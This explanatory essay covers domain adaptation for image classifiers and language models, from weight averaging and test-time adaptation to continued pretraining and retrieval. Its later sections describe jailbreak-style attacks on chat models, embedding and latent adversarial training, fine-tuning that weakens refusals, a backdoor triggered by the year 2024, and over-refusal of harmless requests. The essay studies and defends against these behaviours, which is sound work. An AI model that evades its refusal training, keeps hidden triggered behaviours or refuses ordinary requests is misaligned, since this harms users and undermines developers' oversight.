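The guidance distinguishes updates that go to every device from local ones that differ between sites. For the firm with 20 hospitals, adaptation means local updates, so the plan would have to explain how the firm will test and track 20 versions of the model. A single model for all the hospitals would be simpler to document, which could easily be worth more to the firm than the few thousand dollars of computing at stake.

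## How much of the retraining can be avoided?

Many ways of adapting a model train only a small part of it, and a few change none of its weights. These methods save computing and storage, and some need no labels or no source data. How well they work depends mostly on whether the pretrained features already contain the information needed for the target domain. The table lists them roughly from the largest change to the model to the smallest.

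| Method | What changes | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging (WiSE-FT) | All weights | Labelled data for an ordinary fine-tuning run |
| Source-free adaptation (SHOT) | Everything below the last layer | Unlabelled target data |
| Adapters and low-rank updates | Small added parts, often under 1% of the backbone's size | A few labels per class, or labelled source data |
| Last-layer retraining | The last layer | A small labelled set without the misleading correlation |
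| Entropy minimisation (TENT) | Scales and shifts in the normalisation layers, under 1% of the weights | Unlabelled batches during use |
| Recomputed normalisation statistics | No trained weights | Unlabelled batches during use |
| Input correction | Nothing in the model; a separate network alters its inputs | Source images and unlabelled target images |

### Averaging the old and new weights

Fine-tuning a whole network can distort its pretrained features and make it less accurate on shifted data. WiSE-FT, which Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, introduced, repairs some of this damage afterwards. It averages each fine-tuned weight with its original value:

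$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Here $\theta_0$ holds the original weights, $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. The original model must already be able to do the task, at least roughly. CLIP often can because it learned to match images with captions, so it can classify a photograph by picking the caption that fits best, such as "a photo of a lemon". This is called zero-shot classification because it takes no training on the task.

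Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on five shifted datasets: newly collected photographs, artistic renditions, sketches, ObjectNet, and photographs that an older network had misclassified.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Average of the zero-shot and fully fine-tuned weights | 86.8 | 76.9 |

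The averaged model beats both the original and the fine-tuned model on both measures. When only the last layer differs, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose the original model gives a sketch 6 points for "lemon" and 2 for "tennis ball", while the fine-tuned one gives 3 and 4. The averages are 4.5 and 3, so the averaged model picks "lemon". Wortsman and colleagues found that the original model tended to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet, so the averaged model often gives the answer of whichever model is better on that kind of image.

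This argument doesn't carry over to a whole network, because a network's scores are not linear in its weights. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights usually produces a network that does no better than guessing. Here the fine-tuned network's weights presumably stay close enough to the original's for averaging to work. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) suggests that its own fine-tuning method may move the weights too far for averaging to work.

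WiSE-FT still requires a fine-tuning run, but it avoids some of the hyperparameter tuning. Two learning rates that gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other differed by as much as 8 points under shift. An engineer with no labels from the shifted data couldn't measure this difference, but WiSE-FT's weight averaging makes the choice of learning rate matter much less.

WiSE-FT averages a model's original weights with its fine-tuned ones, but CLIP's original weights are not useful on hospital slides. Singh and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP classified 50.5% of patches correctly at the source hospitals and 51.6% at the new one, which is about chance because half the patches show tumour. This is probably why their tuned version of WiSE-FT ended up not using the original weights.

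### Adapting without the source data

*Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020) introduces SHOT, which needs only the trained model and unlabelled target images. SHOT freezes the last layer and retrains everything below it. The frozen layer still encodes roughly where each class's features lay in the source data, and training moves the target features towards those places.

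With $p_j$ as the predicted class probabilities for target image $j$ and $\bar p$ as their average over all $m$ images, the main part of the loss is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} H(p_j) \;-\; H(\bar p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy $H$ is zero for a completely confident prediction and highest when all classes are equally likely. The first term therefore rewards confidence on each image, and the second rewards spreading the predictions evenly over the classes.

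The first term can still make the model more confident in a wrong class. If the model gives an image 40% for its top class and 30% for the correct one, training may push the 40% towards 100%. To reduce this risk, SHOT computes the centre of each class among the target features and gives each image the class of the nearest centre as a pseudo-label.

Liang and colleagues report 71.8% accuracy on Office-Home, against 67.6% for the best earlier method, even though the earlier methods had the source images. For VisDA, the shared model also takes much less storage than the source images, at about 173 megabytes against almost 8 gigabytes.

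Under label shift, SHOT's second term can force errors, as matching features can, because it favours an even split between the classes even when one is rare. SHOT also retrains most of the network for every target, so it reduces the need for data more than the need for computation.

### Adding a small trainable part

Adapters and low-rank updates freeze the backbone and train a small addition to it. A low-rank update changes a weight matrix $W$ to

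$$W + BA$$

where $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ equally few rows. If $W$ is 1,024 by 1,024, it has about a million weights. With eight columns in $B$ and eight rows in $A$, the update has 16,384, or 1.6% as many. An adapter is a small network that takes the features $x$ and computes a correction $a(x)$, which the model adds to them as $x + r\,a(x)$. Setting $r$ to zero restores the original model.

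Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Rein++*, tested a related method on road scenes, using video game images as the source and real photographs as the target. The model labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on, and is scored on the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over classes. With a frozen backbone and a newly trained output module, the best model scored 69.0% on photographs from cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. Training a small set of extra parameters inside the backbone, under 1% of its size, raised the best score to 71.9%. Adaptation on unlabelled target photographs, with help from a separate segmentation model, raised it to 78.2%.

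So the larger gain came with the target data. The small update mainly made it practical to use them, by cutting the memory needed for a backbone with 6 billion weights from over 80 gigabytes to 31. A firm with 20 hospitals could also store one backbone and 20 small files, but it would still have to test 20 models.

Labelled target examples can train an adapter too, but a small hospital may have none to spare for choosing $r$ and the other settings. Roschkowski (2025), in *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters*, avoids most of this tuning by training several adapters with randomly drawn settings, using 2 to 16 labelled images per class, and averaging their outputs. The average was more accurate than any single adapter, including under shift, and it can be rewritten as one larger adapter.

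### Retraining only the last layer

The smallest change that uses labels is to train a new last layer on frozen features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, show why this can be enough. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every training image had a matching background, with waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Its accuracy was only 38.4% on the worst group, the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy. When they replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey, the same network's worst-group accuracy was 94%. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

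Their method discards the last layer and trains a new one on a small labelled set with equal numbers of examples from every group. The table shows the results on four datasets. In CelebA, where the task is to classify hair colour, blond men make up only 1% of the data. In MultiNLI, where the task is to classify how two sentences relate, words such as "never" falsely suggest a contradiction. CivilComments is the set of online comments from WILDS.

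| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, new last layer | Average, ERM | Average, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

These gains are about as large as those from the best method that trains the whole network with group labels for every training image. Average accuracy falls because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works. The main requirement is the balanced set, because someone has to know which cue is misleading and find labelled examples that break the pattern, such as equal numbers of tumour and healthy tissue images under each stain.

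A new last layer can't use features that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues created images with a simple digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the vehicle perfectly in training, the network's features contained too little information about the vehicle for a new last layer to identify it well.

Their ImageNet experiment added texture-altered copies of the photographs to the training data. Retraining the whole network on both sets raised accuracy on renditions from 23.8% to 27.6%, and retraining only the last layer raised it to 27.2%. On corrupted images, retraining the whole network raised accuracy from 39.8% to 45.7%, but retraining only the last layer raised it to just 40.7%. The existing features were therefore enough to get most of the gain on renditions but little of the gain on corrupted images.

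In *Feature-Space Planes Searcher*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) adjust the last layer without target labels by making its predictions on the target domain both confident and balanced between classes. To motivate the method, they trained a linear classifier on frozen features with labels from both domains. It beat current unsupervised adaptation methods on most tasks, which shows that good decision boundaries existed in those features, but unlabelled data may not be enough to find them.

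### Adapting while the model is in use

Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, survey more than 400 papers on test-time adaptation. The simplest version only recomputes averages. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which transform each feature $x$ as

$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained weights. In batch normalisation, a deployed model normally uses the source values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Test-time normalisation replaces them with values from the current batch.

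Suppose a feature averages 1 for tumour and −1 for healthy tissue, and the classifier separates them at 0. A new stain adds 3 to both, so the classifier labels every patch as tumour. If half the batch is tumour, the batch mean is 3, and subtracting it restores the original values. If the batch has no tumour, its mean is 2, and subtracting it moves the healthy patches to 0, on the boundary. Even with 10% tumour, they end up at −0.2 instead of −1. This happens because the batch mean depends on the class proportions as well as the stain.

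TENT (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) recomputes the batch-normalization statistics and also updates the scale and shift parameters, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, taking one gradient step per batch to lower the average entropy of the predictions. On the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, recomputing the statistics alone raised accuracy from 59.2% to 82.7%, and TENT raised it to 85.7%. DANN, which had access to the source data, reached 81.7%. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, TENT reached 56.0%, compared with 49.8% for a network trained on adversarially chosen noise.

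These are large gains for so little work. However, on the hard shift from MNIST digits to photographs of house numbers, TENT lowered accuracy from 28.7% to 20.2%, while a method that trained on both domains reached 61.3%. Wang and colleagues also shuffled the images and used batches of 64 or 128, so each batch contained a mix of classes, whereas a scanner working through one slide may produce hundreds of similar patches in a row.

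### Why entropy minimisation can collapse

A model that calls every patch "tumour" with complete confidence has zero entropy, so nothing in TENT's loss rules it out. With two classes, let $z$ be a patch's score and $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ its predicted probability of tumour. A gradient step that lowers the entropy pushes the score in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial z} = z\,p\,(1-p)$$

Training pushes positive scores up and negative scores down, which does no harm if each patch's score can move separately. But the model uses the same weights for every patch. Suppose 70 patches have a score of 1 and 30 healthy patches have a score of −1, and training can only add the same amount to all of them. Every score rises because more of them are positive. Once the healthy patches' scores cross zero, training pushes them up too, and the model ends up classifying all 100 patches as tumour.

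If the scores had been 3 and −3, the process would have stopped with the healthy patches at about −2.2. Very confident predictions push only weakly, and the healthy patches push back harder as they become less certain. In this simple model, collapse is therefore most likely when predictions are uncertain, as they often are after a large shift.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes two remedies for collapse. EATA updates the model only on low-entropy predictions, and SAR favours weights for which small changes barely affect the entropy. SHOT's second term also prevents collapse. However, low-entropy predictions can still be wrong, and SHOT's term assumes balanced classes.

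### Small batches and long streams

Small batches are a common difficulty for test-time adaptation. In tests of TENT on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) found that results varied a lot between batch sizes of 1 and 16 but much less from 16 to 128. The network tested used layer normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each image, so it should be less sensitive to batch size than networks with batch normalisation. Larger batches helped little with the hardest corruptions, such as heavy noise. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) used batches of ten images instead of the intended one, because some methods work poorly on single images.

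Errors can build up over long streams. *BoTTA* (2025), a benchmark for phones and other small devices, shows one network becoming more accurate as it processed more batches, while a vision transformer became less accurate. A device that keeps only the latest version of the transformer would therefore end up with a less accurate one. Storing earlier versions takes memory, and choosing between them is difficult without labels.

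Adaptation also takes time, which many comparisons ignore. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (2023) counted that time against each method, and most methods, though not SHOT, became less accurate at every batch size. *Tempora* (2026) also treats the usefulness of test-time adaptation as dependent on the time available.

The best settings also depend on the network. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) found that adapting only the normalisation weights worked best for convolutional networks, while adapting all the weights worked best for vision transformers. The learning rate and the number of passes through the data were crucial for every model and method it studied, but a deployed model has no target labels to use in choosing them.

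A model that keeps changing is harder to check and easier to attack. TENT's prediction for a patch depends on the other patches in its batch and on those it processed earlier, so an old test result may no longer describe the current model. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu et al., 2023) describes an attack that was highly effective against six such methods.

### Correcting the input

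An engineer can also leave the classifier fixed and alter the images it receives. In *Light-weight calibrator*, Ye, Wu and colleagues train a small network to add a limited change to each image, so that target images look like source images to the classifier. This is almost an adversarial attack in reverse, because the small change corrects the classifier's output instead of causing an error. The calibrator learns to fool two domain classifiers, one for pixels and one for features.

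The calibrator has between 0.25% and 5.8% as many weights as the model it serves. With it, the model averaged 96.6% accuracy over three shifts between digit datasets, compared with 95.1% for the best earlier method. The calibrator learns to leave source images nearly unchanged, so the model keeps its accuracy on them. It would suit a device whose model is difficult to update.

Ye and colleagues assume that both domains have the same classes. Like DANN, the calibrator matches overall distributions, so it probably has the same weakness under label shift. A fixed classifier can also make new mistakes on inputs the calibrator has changed, so someone would still have to test the calibrator and classifier together.

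### Paying for pretraining once

A backbone already trained on enough kinds of images may need little adaptation. Zero-shot CLIP's accuracy was on average only 3 points lower on the five shifted datasets than on ImageNet, while the fully fine-tuned version's accuracy dropped by almost 18.

The small gap is partly due to the choice of tests. CLIP scored 89.0% on renditions, higher than on ImageNet, but that test has only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It scored 60.9% on sketches. It is more informative to compare CLIP with ordinary ImageNet models that have the same ImageNet accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues cite Taori and colleagues' work, in which zero-shot CLIP was the first method to do substantially and consistently better than such models on these shifts.

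In 2022, Fang and colleagues tested whether CLIP's robustness came from the size of its training set, the diversity of that data, the use of language during training and testing, or the loss function. Diversity explained most of the gain, and the other factors explained little or none of it. This makes sense because CLIP was trained on images from the web, which include sketches, paintings and badly framed photographs. A sketch is therefore much less of a shift for CLIP than for a model trained on ImageNet photographs.

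Broad pretraining is therefore consistent with the complaint that robustness depends on large datasets, but it changes who has to collect them. CLIP's developers gathered their captioned images once, and thousands of users can now do without their own. The result on diversity also suggests that size matters less than the complaint implies.

Pretrained models help least when the user's images are rare on the web. Zero-shot CLIP scored below 30% on the WILDS satellite and camera-trap data. On hospital slides it has no out-of-distribution gap, but only because its accuracy is around chance at every hospital. Pathology foundation models help somewhat, but their features still strongly encode which hospital a slide came from. Training on more slides from the same few hospitals might not change that.

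### Leaving the model alone

The remaining option is to leave the model as it is and pass unfamiliar inputs to a person. The simplest rule for selecting those inputs uses the model's confidence. Wang and colleagues found on corrupted images that predictions with higher entropy, meaning lower confidence, were wrong more often, and that entropy rose with the severity of the corruption. A hospital could therefore use a sudden rise in average entropy as a sign that something has changed, without needing any labels.

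Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 patches right and refers the 300 it is least confident about to a pathologist. If those include 140 of the 200 mistakes, the model is right on 640 of the 700 patches it keeps, or 91%. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the 300 will contain about 60 mistakes, and accuracy on the rest stays at 80%. A stain that makes healthy tissue look convincingly like tumour could have this effect or worse.

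Another approach is to refer inputs whose features lie far from those of the source data. This can catch mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence, but it may also refer far too many inputs. Pathology features identify the hospital so clearly that the detector could flag every slide from a new hospital, including those the classifier classifies correctly. Neither approach can detect concept shift when the inputs look the same as before.

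Referring a slide to a pathologist is safer than misdiagnosing it, but frequent referrals can remove the reason for using the model. At the second hospital in the study by Hernandez and colleagues, the triage threshold cleared so few benign slides that a pathologist would still need to read nearly all of them. The pathologist's diagnoses could serve as target labels for later fine-tuning. Because they would come mostly from difficult or unusual slides, the hospital should also label a random sample before using them to estimate the model's accuracy.

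## Do the same limits hold for large language models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. Large language models learn to predict text and can then answer questions or follow instructions. They are easier to adapt in one respect, because a user can put target data in the prompt. Adversarial training also needs fewer resources for these models than it first seemed to. But both remedies tend to fail on changes that the training data didn't cover.

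### Continued pretraining on target text

Engineers usually adapt a language model without labels by continuing its pretraining on text from the target domain. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, tested this on RoBERTa, a 2019 model trained to fill in hidden words in 160 gigabytes of text. For each of four domains, they trained a copy of the model on one pass through 2 to 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then fine-tuned it on labelled examples. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over five runs. The last column is for continued pretraining on only the task's own training text, without its labels.

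| Domain and task | No extra pretraining | Domain text | Text from an unrelated domain | Task text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical: chemicals and proteins | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 | 82.6 |
| Biomedical: roles of sentences in abstracts | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.7 |
| Computer science: reasons for citations | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| Computer science: relations between terms | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 79.3 |
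| News: partisan articles | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 | 90.4 |
| News: topics | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| Reviews: helpfulness | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 68.5 |
| Reviews: opinions of films | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 95.5 |

Domain text helped most with computer science papers, whose vocabulary overlaps little with RoBERTa's original text. It helped less with news and reviews, which overlap a lot. (The 12-point gain on citations is imprecise, because that test has only 139 examples.) Text from an unrelated domain lowered the score on five of the eight tasks, so more training alone doesn't explain the gains.

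Pretraining on task text worked better than pretraining on domain text on five tasks, although there was far less task text. In one experiment with 500 labelled sentences from medical abstracts, pretraining on 47 gigabytes of biomedical papers raised F1 from 79.3 to 82.5. Pretraining on 27 megabytes of unlabelled sentences from the same source as the task, less than a thousandth as much text, raised it to 83.4. Pretraining on the 500 sentences alone added half a point to the original 79.3 and was nearly 60 times faster than pretraining on the biomedical papers.

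Gains from pretraining on such narrow text may not transfer to other tasks. After pretraining on the abstracts task, the model scored 80.4 on the chemicals and proteins task, below the 81.9 it reached with no extra pretraining, although both tasks are biomedical.

Continued pretraining did not help on the two WILDS text datasets. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the model's original training text already resembled the comments and reviews, and the small gains on reviews in the table fit this explanation. They also note that those datasets focus on minority groups and unusual users, whereas Gururangan and colleagues adapted the model to new kinds of text.

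### What it does for newer models

In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) adapted eight Qwen chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights each, to German medicine by training them on 9.5 billion tokens from medical web pages. Continued pretraining is known to damage a chat model's ability to follow instructions (Zhang, Mai and Flek, 2025, *IKnow*), so they merged the adapted weights with the original ones, much as WiSE-FT does, but along a curve instead of a straight line.

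They measured factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions and had another language model compare free-text answers from before and after adaptation. Most models improved on both measures, but the factual gains were modest. After adaptation, the smallest Qwen2.5 model did slightly worse on the factual questions, and the largest Qwen3 model did slightly worse on free-text answers.

The free-text scores reached 90% of their eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for the factual scores. The early improvement was mostly in style. If training stops at 2 billion tokens, the model may therefore write like a German doctor without much gain in medical knowledge. The difference in speed is only suggestive (P = 0.06, from six models), and no medical experts checked the answers.

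Adaptation can partly make up for a model's smaller size. Before adaptation, the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model scored 0.26 in free-text comparisons with the general 14-billion version, where 0.5 means parity. After adaptation, it scored 0.46. The smaller models stayed much further behind the next size up.

The computing is affordable for a company, if not trivial. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so one pass through the medical text with 7 billion weights takes

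$$6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times (9.5 \times 10^9) \approx 4 \times 10^{20}$$

operations. That is less than half of what Bartoldson and colleagues used for their best CIFAR-10 network. A GPU that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 1,100 hours, or $2,200 at $2 an hour.

The text may be harder to get. A hospital with a million notes of 500 tokens each has only 0.5 billion tokens, less than a third of what the free-text scores typically needed. Its notes would be more relevant than web pages, and the earlier results suggest that relevance can make up for having much less text. But those results are for classification with a much older model, so it isn't clear that half a billion tokens would teach a chat model many new facts.

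*Beyond Static Models*, a 2026 survey of continual learning, names forgetting, the loss of general abilities, as the main risk of continued pretraining. But Doll and colleagues saw no severe loss on general tests, possibly because they merged the old weights back in.

### Putting target data in the prompt

A chat model can also use target data without any training. One option is to put a few labelled examples in the prompt before the new case. Another is retrieval, where a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to each question. *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2026) combines the two by searching for suitable examples, and treats this as a form of domain adaptation.

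Labelled examples in a prompt can convey a concept shift, which unlabelled text cannot. If a hospital draws the line between two diagnoses differently from the textbooks, a few of its own reports or a sentence stating the rule may be enough. Retrieval is more useful for facts, such as a drug's current dosage. When the dosage changes, someone only has to replace the document, whereas a model that learned the old dosage in training would need more training. One unchanged model can also serve all 20 hospitals in the earlier example.

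Doll and colleagues recommend retrieval over continued pretraining alone for questions that depend on precise facts. They cite two studies from 2024, in which retrieval made clinical answers more factual and raised the same model's accuracy on medical questions. These results show that retrieval helps, but not how much better it is than continued pretraining on the same documents.

Retrieval moves the cost from training to use. Reading a token takes about two operations per weight, so adding 3,000 tokens of documents to a question costs a model with 7 billion weights about $4.2 \times 10^{13}$ operations. At that rate, retrieval would use as much compute as the German medical training after about 9.5 million questions. A hospital that asks 1,000 questions a day would take 26 years to get there. For a company with millions of users, the extra reading could cost more than training within days.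 (If every prompt contains the same examples, the system can process them once and reuse the result, which makes them much cheaper.)

This approach can fail if the search returns the wrong document, or if the model misreads the right one because it doesn't understand German medical abbreviations. Continued pretraining could help with the second problem, so it can make sense to combine the two approaches.

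### Adversarial training for refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Users have found many ways to word or extend a request so that the model answers anyway. Adversarial training is meant to prevent this by searching for such prompts during training and teaching the model to refuse them.

Searching for adversarial prompts is much harder than searching for adversarial images. Pixel values can be changed slightly, so the gradient shows which small step to take. A prompt consists of separate tokens, with no valid token halfway between two others. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ ten-token sequences. Search methods use gradients to suggest replacement tokens, but they still have to test many candidates.

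Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) avoid this search in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. The first layer of a language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. These numbers can change gradually, so the attack uses PGD to alter them, by at most 5 to 10% of an embedding's typical size. The altered embeddings usually don't correspond to real words, but training doesn't require them to.

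One version of the method minimises

$$-\log p(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \log p(y_{\text{harm}} \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log p(y_u \mid x_u)$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request and $\delta$ is the change to its embeddings that makes a harmful reply $y_{\text{harm}}$ most likely. The first term makes a refusal $y_{\text{safe}}$ more likely under that change, and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The third is ordinary training on harmless conversations $x_u$ with good replies $y_u$, included because a model could satisfy the first two terms by refusing everything.

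R2D2, an earlier method that searches over actual text, needs about 2,570 passes through the network for each attacked example, while the embedding method needs 20. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that the embedding method reduces computation by a factor of at least 299 over a whole training run. The search is still the most computationally demanding part of the text-based approach, according to *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026).

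Models trained on altered embeddings also became more resistant to attacks written in real text, which wasn't guaranteed. Under one type of attack, R2D2 complied with 40% of harmful requests and a comparable embedding-trained model with 10%. Phi-3-mini, a small model, resisted every attack in the main tests after training with a variant of the method. But each test used only 40 harmful requests, so a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%.

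### Perturbing the layers inside

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, go further and alter the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. They argue that activations represent more abstract features than embeddings, so attacking them might reach the source of a harmful reply more directly. In their experiments, they altered them at four layers at once.

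The table gives their results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Attack success is averaged over six tests, one of which is just the harmful question. Compute is relative to ordinary refusal training, which uses pairs of safe and harmful replies with no attack.

| Training | Compute | Average attack success | Most successful attack | Knowledge test (MMLU) | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
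| None beyond the original | – | 19.6% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 100% |
| Refusal training | 1 | 6.0% | 14.3% | 63.9% | 100% |
| The same, with altered embeddings and activations | 9 | 1.8% | 6.8% | 61.3% | 99.8% |

Ordinary refusal training produced most of the improvement with a ninth of the compute. It also raised the success rate of one type of attack from 8.9% to 14.3%, and the adversarial version reversed this increase. The true rates may be lower, because the automatic grader counted some failed attacks as successes.

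Even at nine times the compute, each of these runs took less than 12 hours on one GPU and cost under $24 at the same price as before. R2D2 used more than 700 times as many passes through the network on a similar model, and about 36 times as many GPU hours.

The loss of general ability is also much smaller than for images, where robust networks often lost 8 or more points of clean accuracy. This is probably because the attack applies only to harmful requests. A chat model trained this way can answer ordinary questions much as it did before, while an image classifier has to give a stable answer on every image.

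### Refusing the wrong things

Adversarial training can make a model refuse harmless requests, and knowledge tests can miss this. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused the request "Tell me a story", apparently because its harmful training examples were mostly blunt commands and it had learned to refuse requests phrased that way. When they phrased requests politely, the model answered this one but also some harmful ones.

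The blunt style is a spurious feature, like the water in the background of a duck photo. Standard knowledge tests don't reveal the problem because they usually present questions without chat formatting, and the refusals appear only with it. The models trained on embeddings refused far fewer harmless requests, but Xhonneux and colleagues saw some of the same sensitivity to style in them. Fixing this would require harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones, and harmful requests in other styles, rather than more attack steps on the same blunt commands.

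### Does size help?

Among the vision models that Zimmerli and colleagues tested, larger ones were more robust. The pattern is less regular for language models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues attacked models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights, most of which they had fine-tuned as classifiers. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion weights. But on spam detection, one 50-fold increase in size made attacks more successful. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also finds that size alone doesn't consistently make chat models more robust.

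Adversarial training had a much more reliable effect. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved. These tasks may need less data than Schmidt and colleagues' theory might suggest, because they have two possible answers and the models had already learned a great deal of language.

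Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach the same robustness, but more compute overall because each round used more. The total was still small compared with pretraining. For one family of models on spam detection, adversarial training with 0.001% of the pretraining compute reduced attack success from 50% to under 10% at a fixed attack strength.

Attackers can spend more compute too. Howe and colleagues measured how much more an attacker has to spend to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender trains for longer. If attack compute $A$ grows with defence compute $D$ as

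$$A \propto D^{s}$$

then an $s$ below 1 favours the attacker, and $s$ was below 1 for every model size. With $s = 0.5$, for example, a defender who doubles the training compute forces the attacker to spend only 41% more. Larger models start from a better position, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage. That would require the trend to continue well beyond the sizes they tested. They also used a slow text-based search for training, and a cheaper method could improve the defender's position.

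### Does the protection carry over to other attacks?

How well adversarial training protects a large language model from a new attack depends on how different that attack is from the one used in training. Howe and colleagues trained models to resist adversarial text added to the end of a prompt. Models of every size were also protected against a weaker method of choosing that text. When the text was moved to just before the end, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When it was moved to the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

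Training on a weak attack was also a poor defence against a strong one. After small models were trained on random added text, the strongest attack still succeeded against them almost 75% of the time, down from over 95%. The improvement was even smaller for large models.

Altering embeddings or activations covers a wider range of attacks because it doesn't fix the wording or position of the added text. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between robustness to altered embeddings and robustness to one text attack, but their P value implies that they calculated it from only four models. Sheshadri and colleagues could still find prompts by hand that got past their best model. Developers can't list every possible change in advance, which is also the problem with new stains.

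### Fine-tuning can weaken refusals

The two remedies can also interfere with each other. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own reports could therefore make the model less safe, even if the reports contain nothing harmful.

This resembles catastrophic forgetting, since the fine-tuning data contain no harmful requests. The data also consist almost entirely of helpful answers, which may push the model towards answering everything. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work suggesting that safety training mostly suppresses harmful abilities and leaves them in the network. If so, a small change to the weights could bring them back.

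More recent studies of adaptation don't settle how common this is. Doll and colleagues found that general abilities survived continued pretraining, but they didn't test refusals. Merging in the original weights might preserve some of the refusals as well. Another precaution is to add refusal examples to the fine-tuning data, like keeping some source data to prevent forgetting. With either method, someone has to test the refusals again after each update.

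Adversarial training can also teach a model to recognise the test without removing the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a case in which it strengthened a harmful behaviour that appeared only when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. In their own experiments, altering the model's activations during training helped remove such hidden behaviours, even though the training didn't use the trigger.

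### Separate classifiers

A developer can add classifiers around the chat model instead of retraining it. An input classifier checks each request before the chat model answers, and an output classifier checks the reply before the user sees it. If either detects something harmful, the system refuses. Fine-tuning the chat model leaves these classifiers unchanged, and the developer can update them without testing the chat model's medical knowledge again.

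The experiments by Howe and colleagues give some idea of how much data this takes, since most of their models were classifiers. They used 20,000 labelled examples per task, which was enough for a model with only 7.6 million weights to detect spam with 98% accuracy. On a task built from people's judgements of which reply was less harmful, accuracy ranged from 59% for the smallest model to 71% for the largest, where guessing would give 50%. Harm is evidently much harder to label and learn than spam. The classifiers were also easy to attack until they were adversarially trained themselves.

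A safety classifier needs many harmless examples too, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so about nine in ten blocked requests are harmless. If it wrongly blocked only 0.1%, it would block about 100 harmless requests. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, a developer would need to test about 3,000 harmless requests without the classifier blocking any. For a hospital, these should include questions about overdoses and poisons, which a general classifier might easily block.

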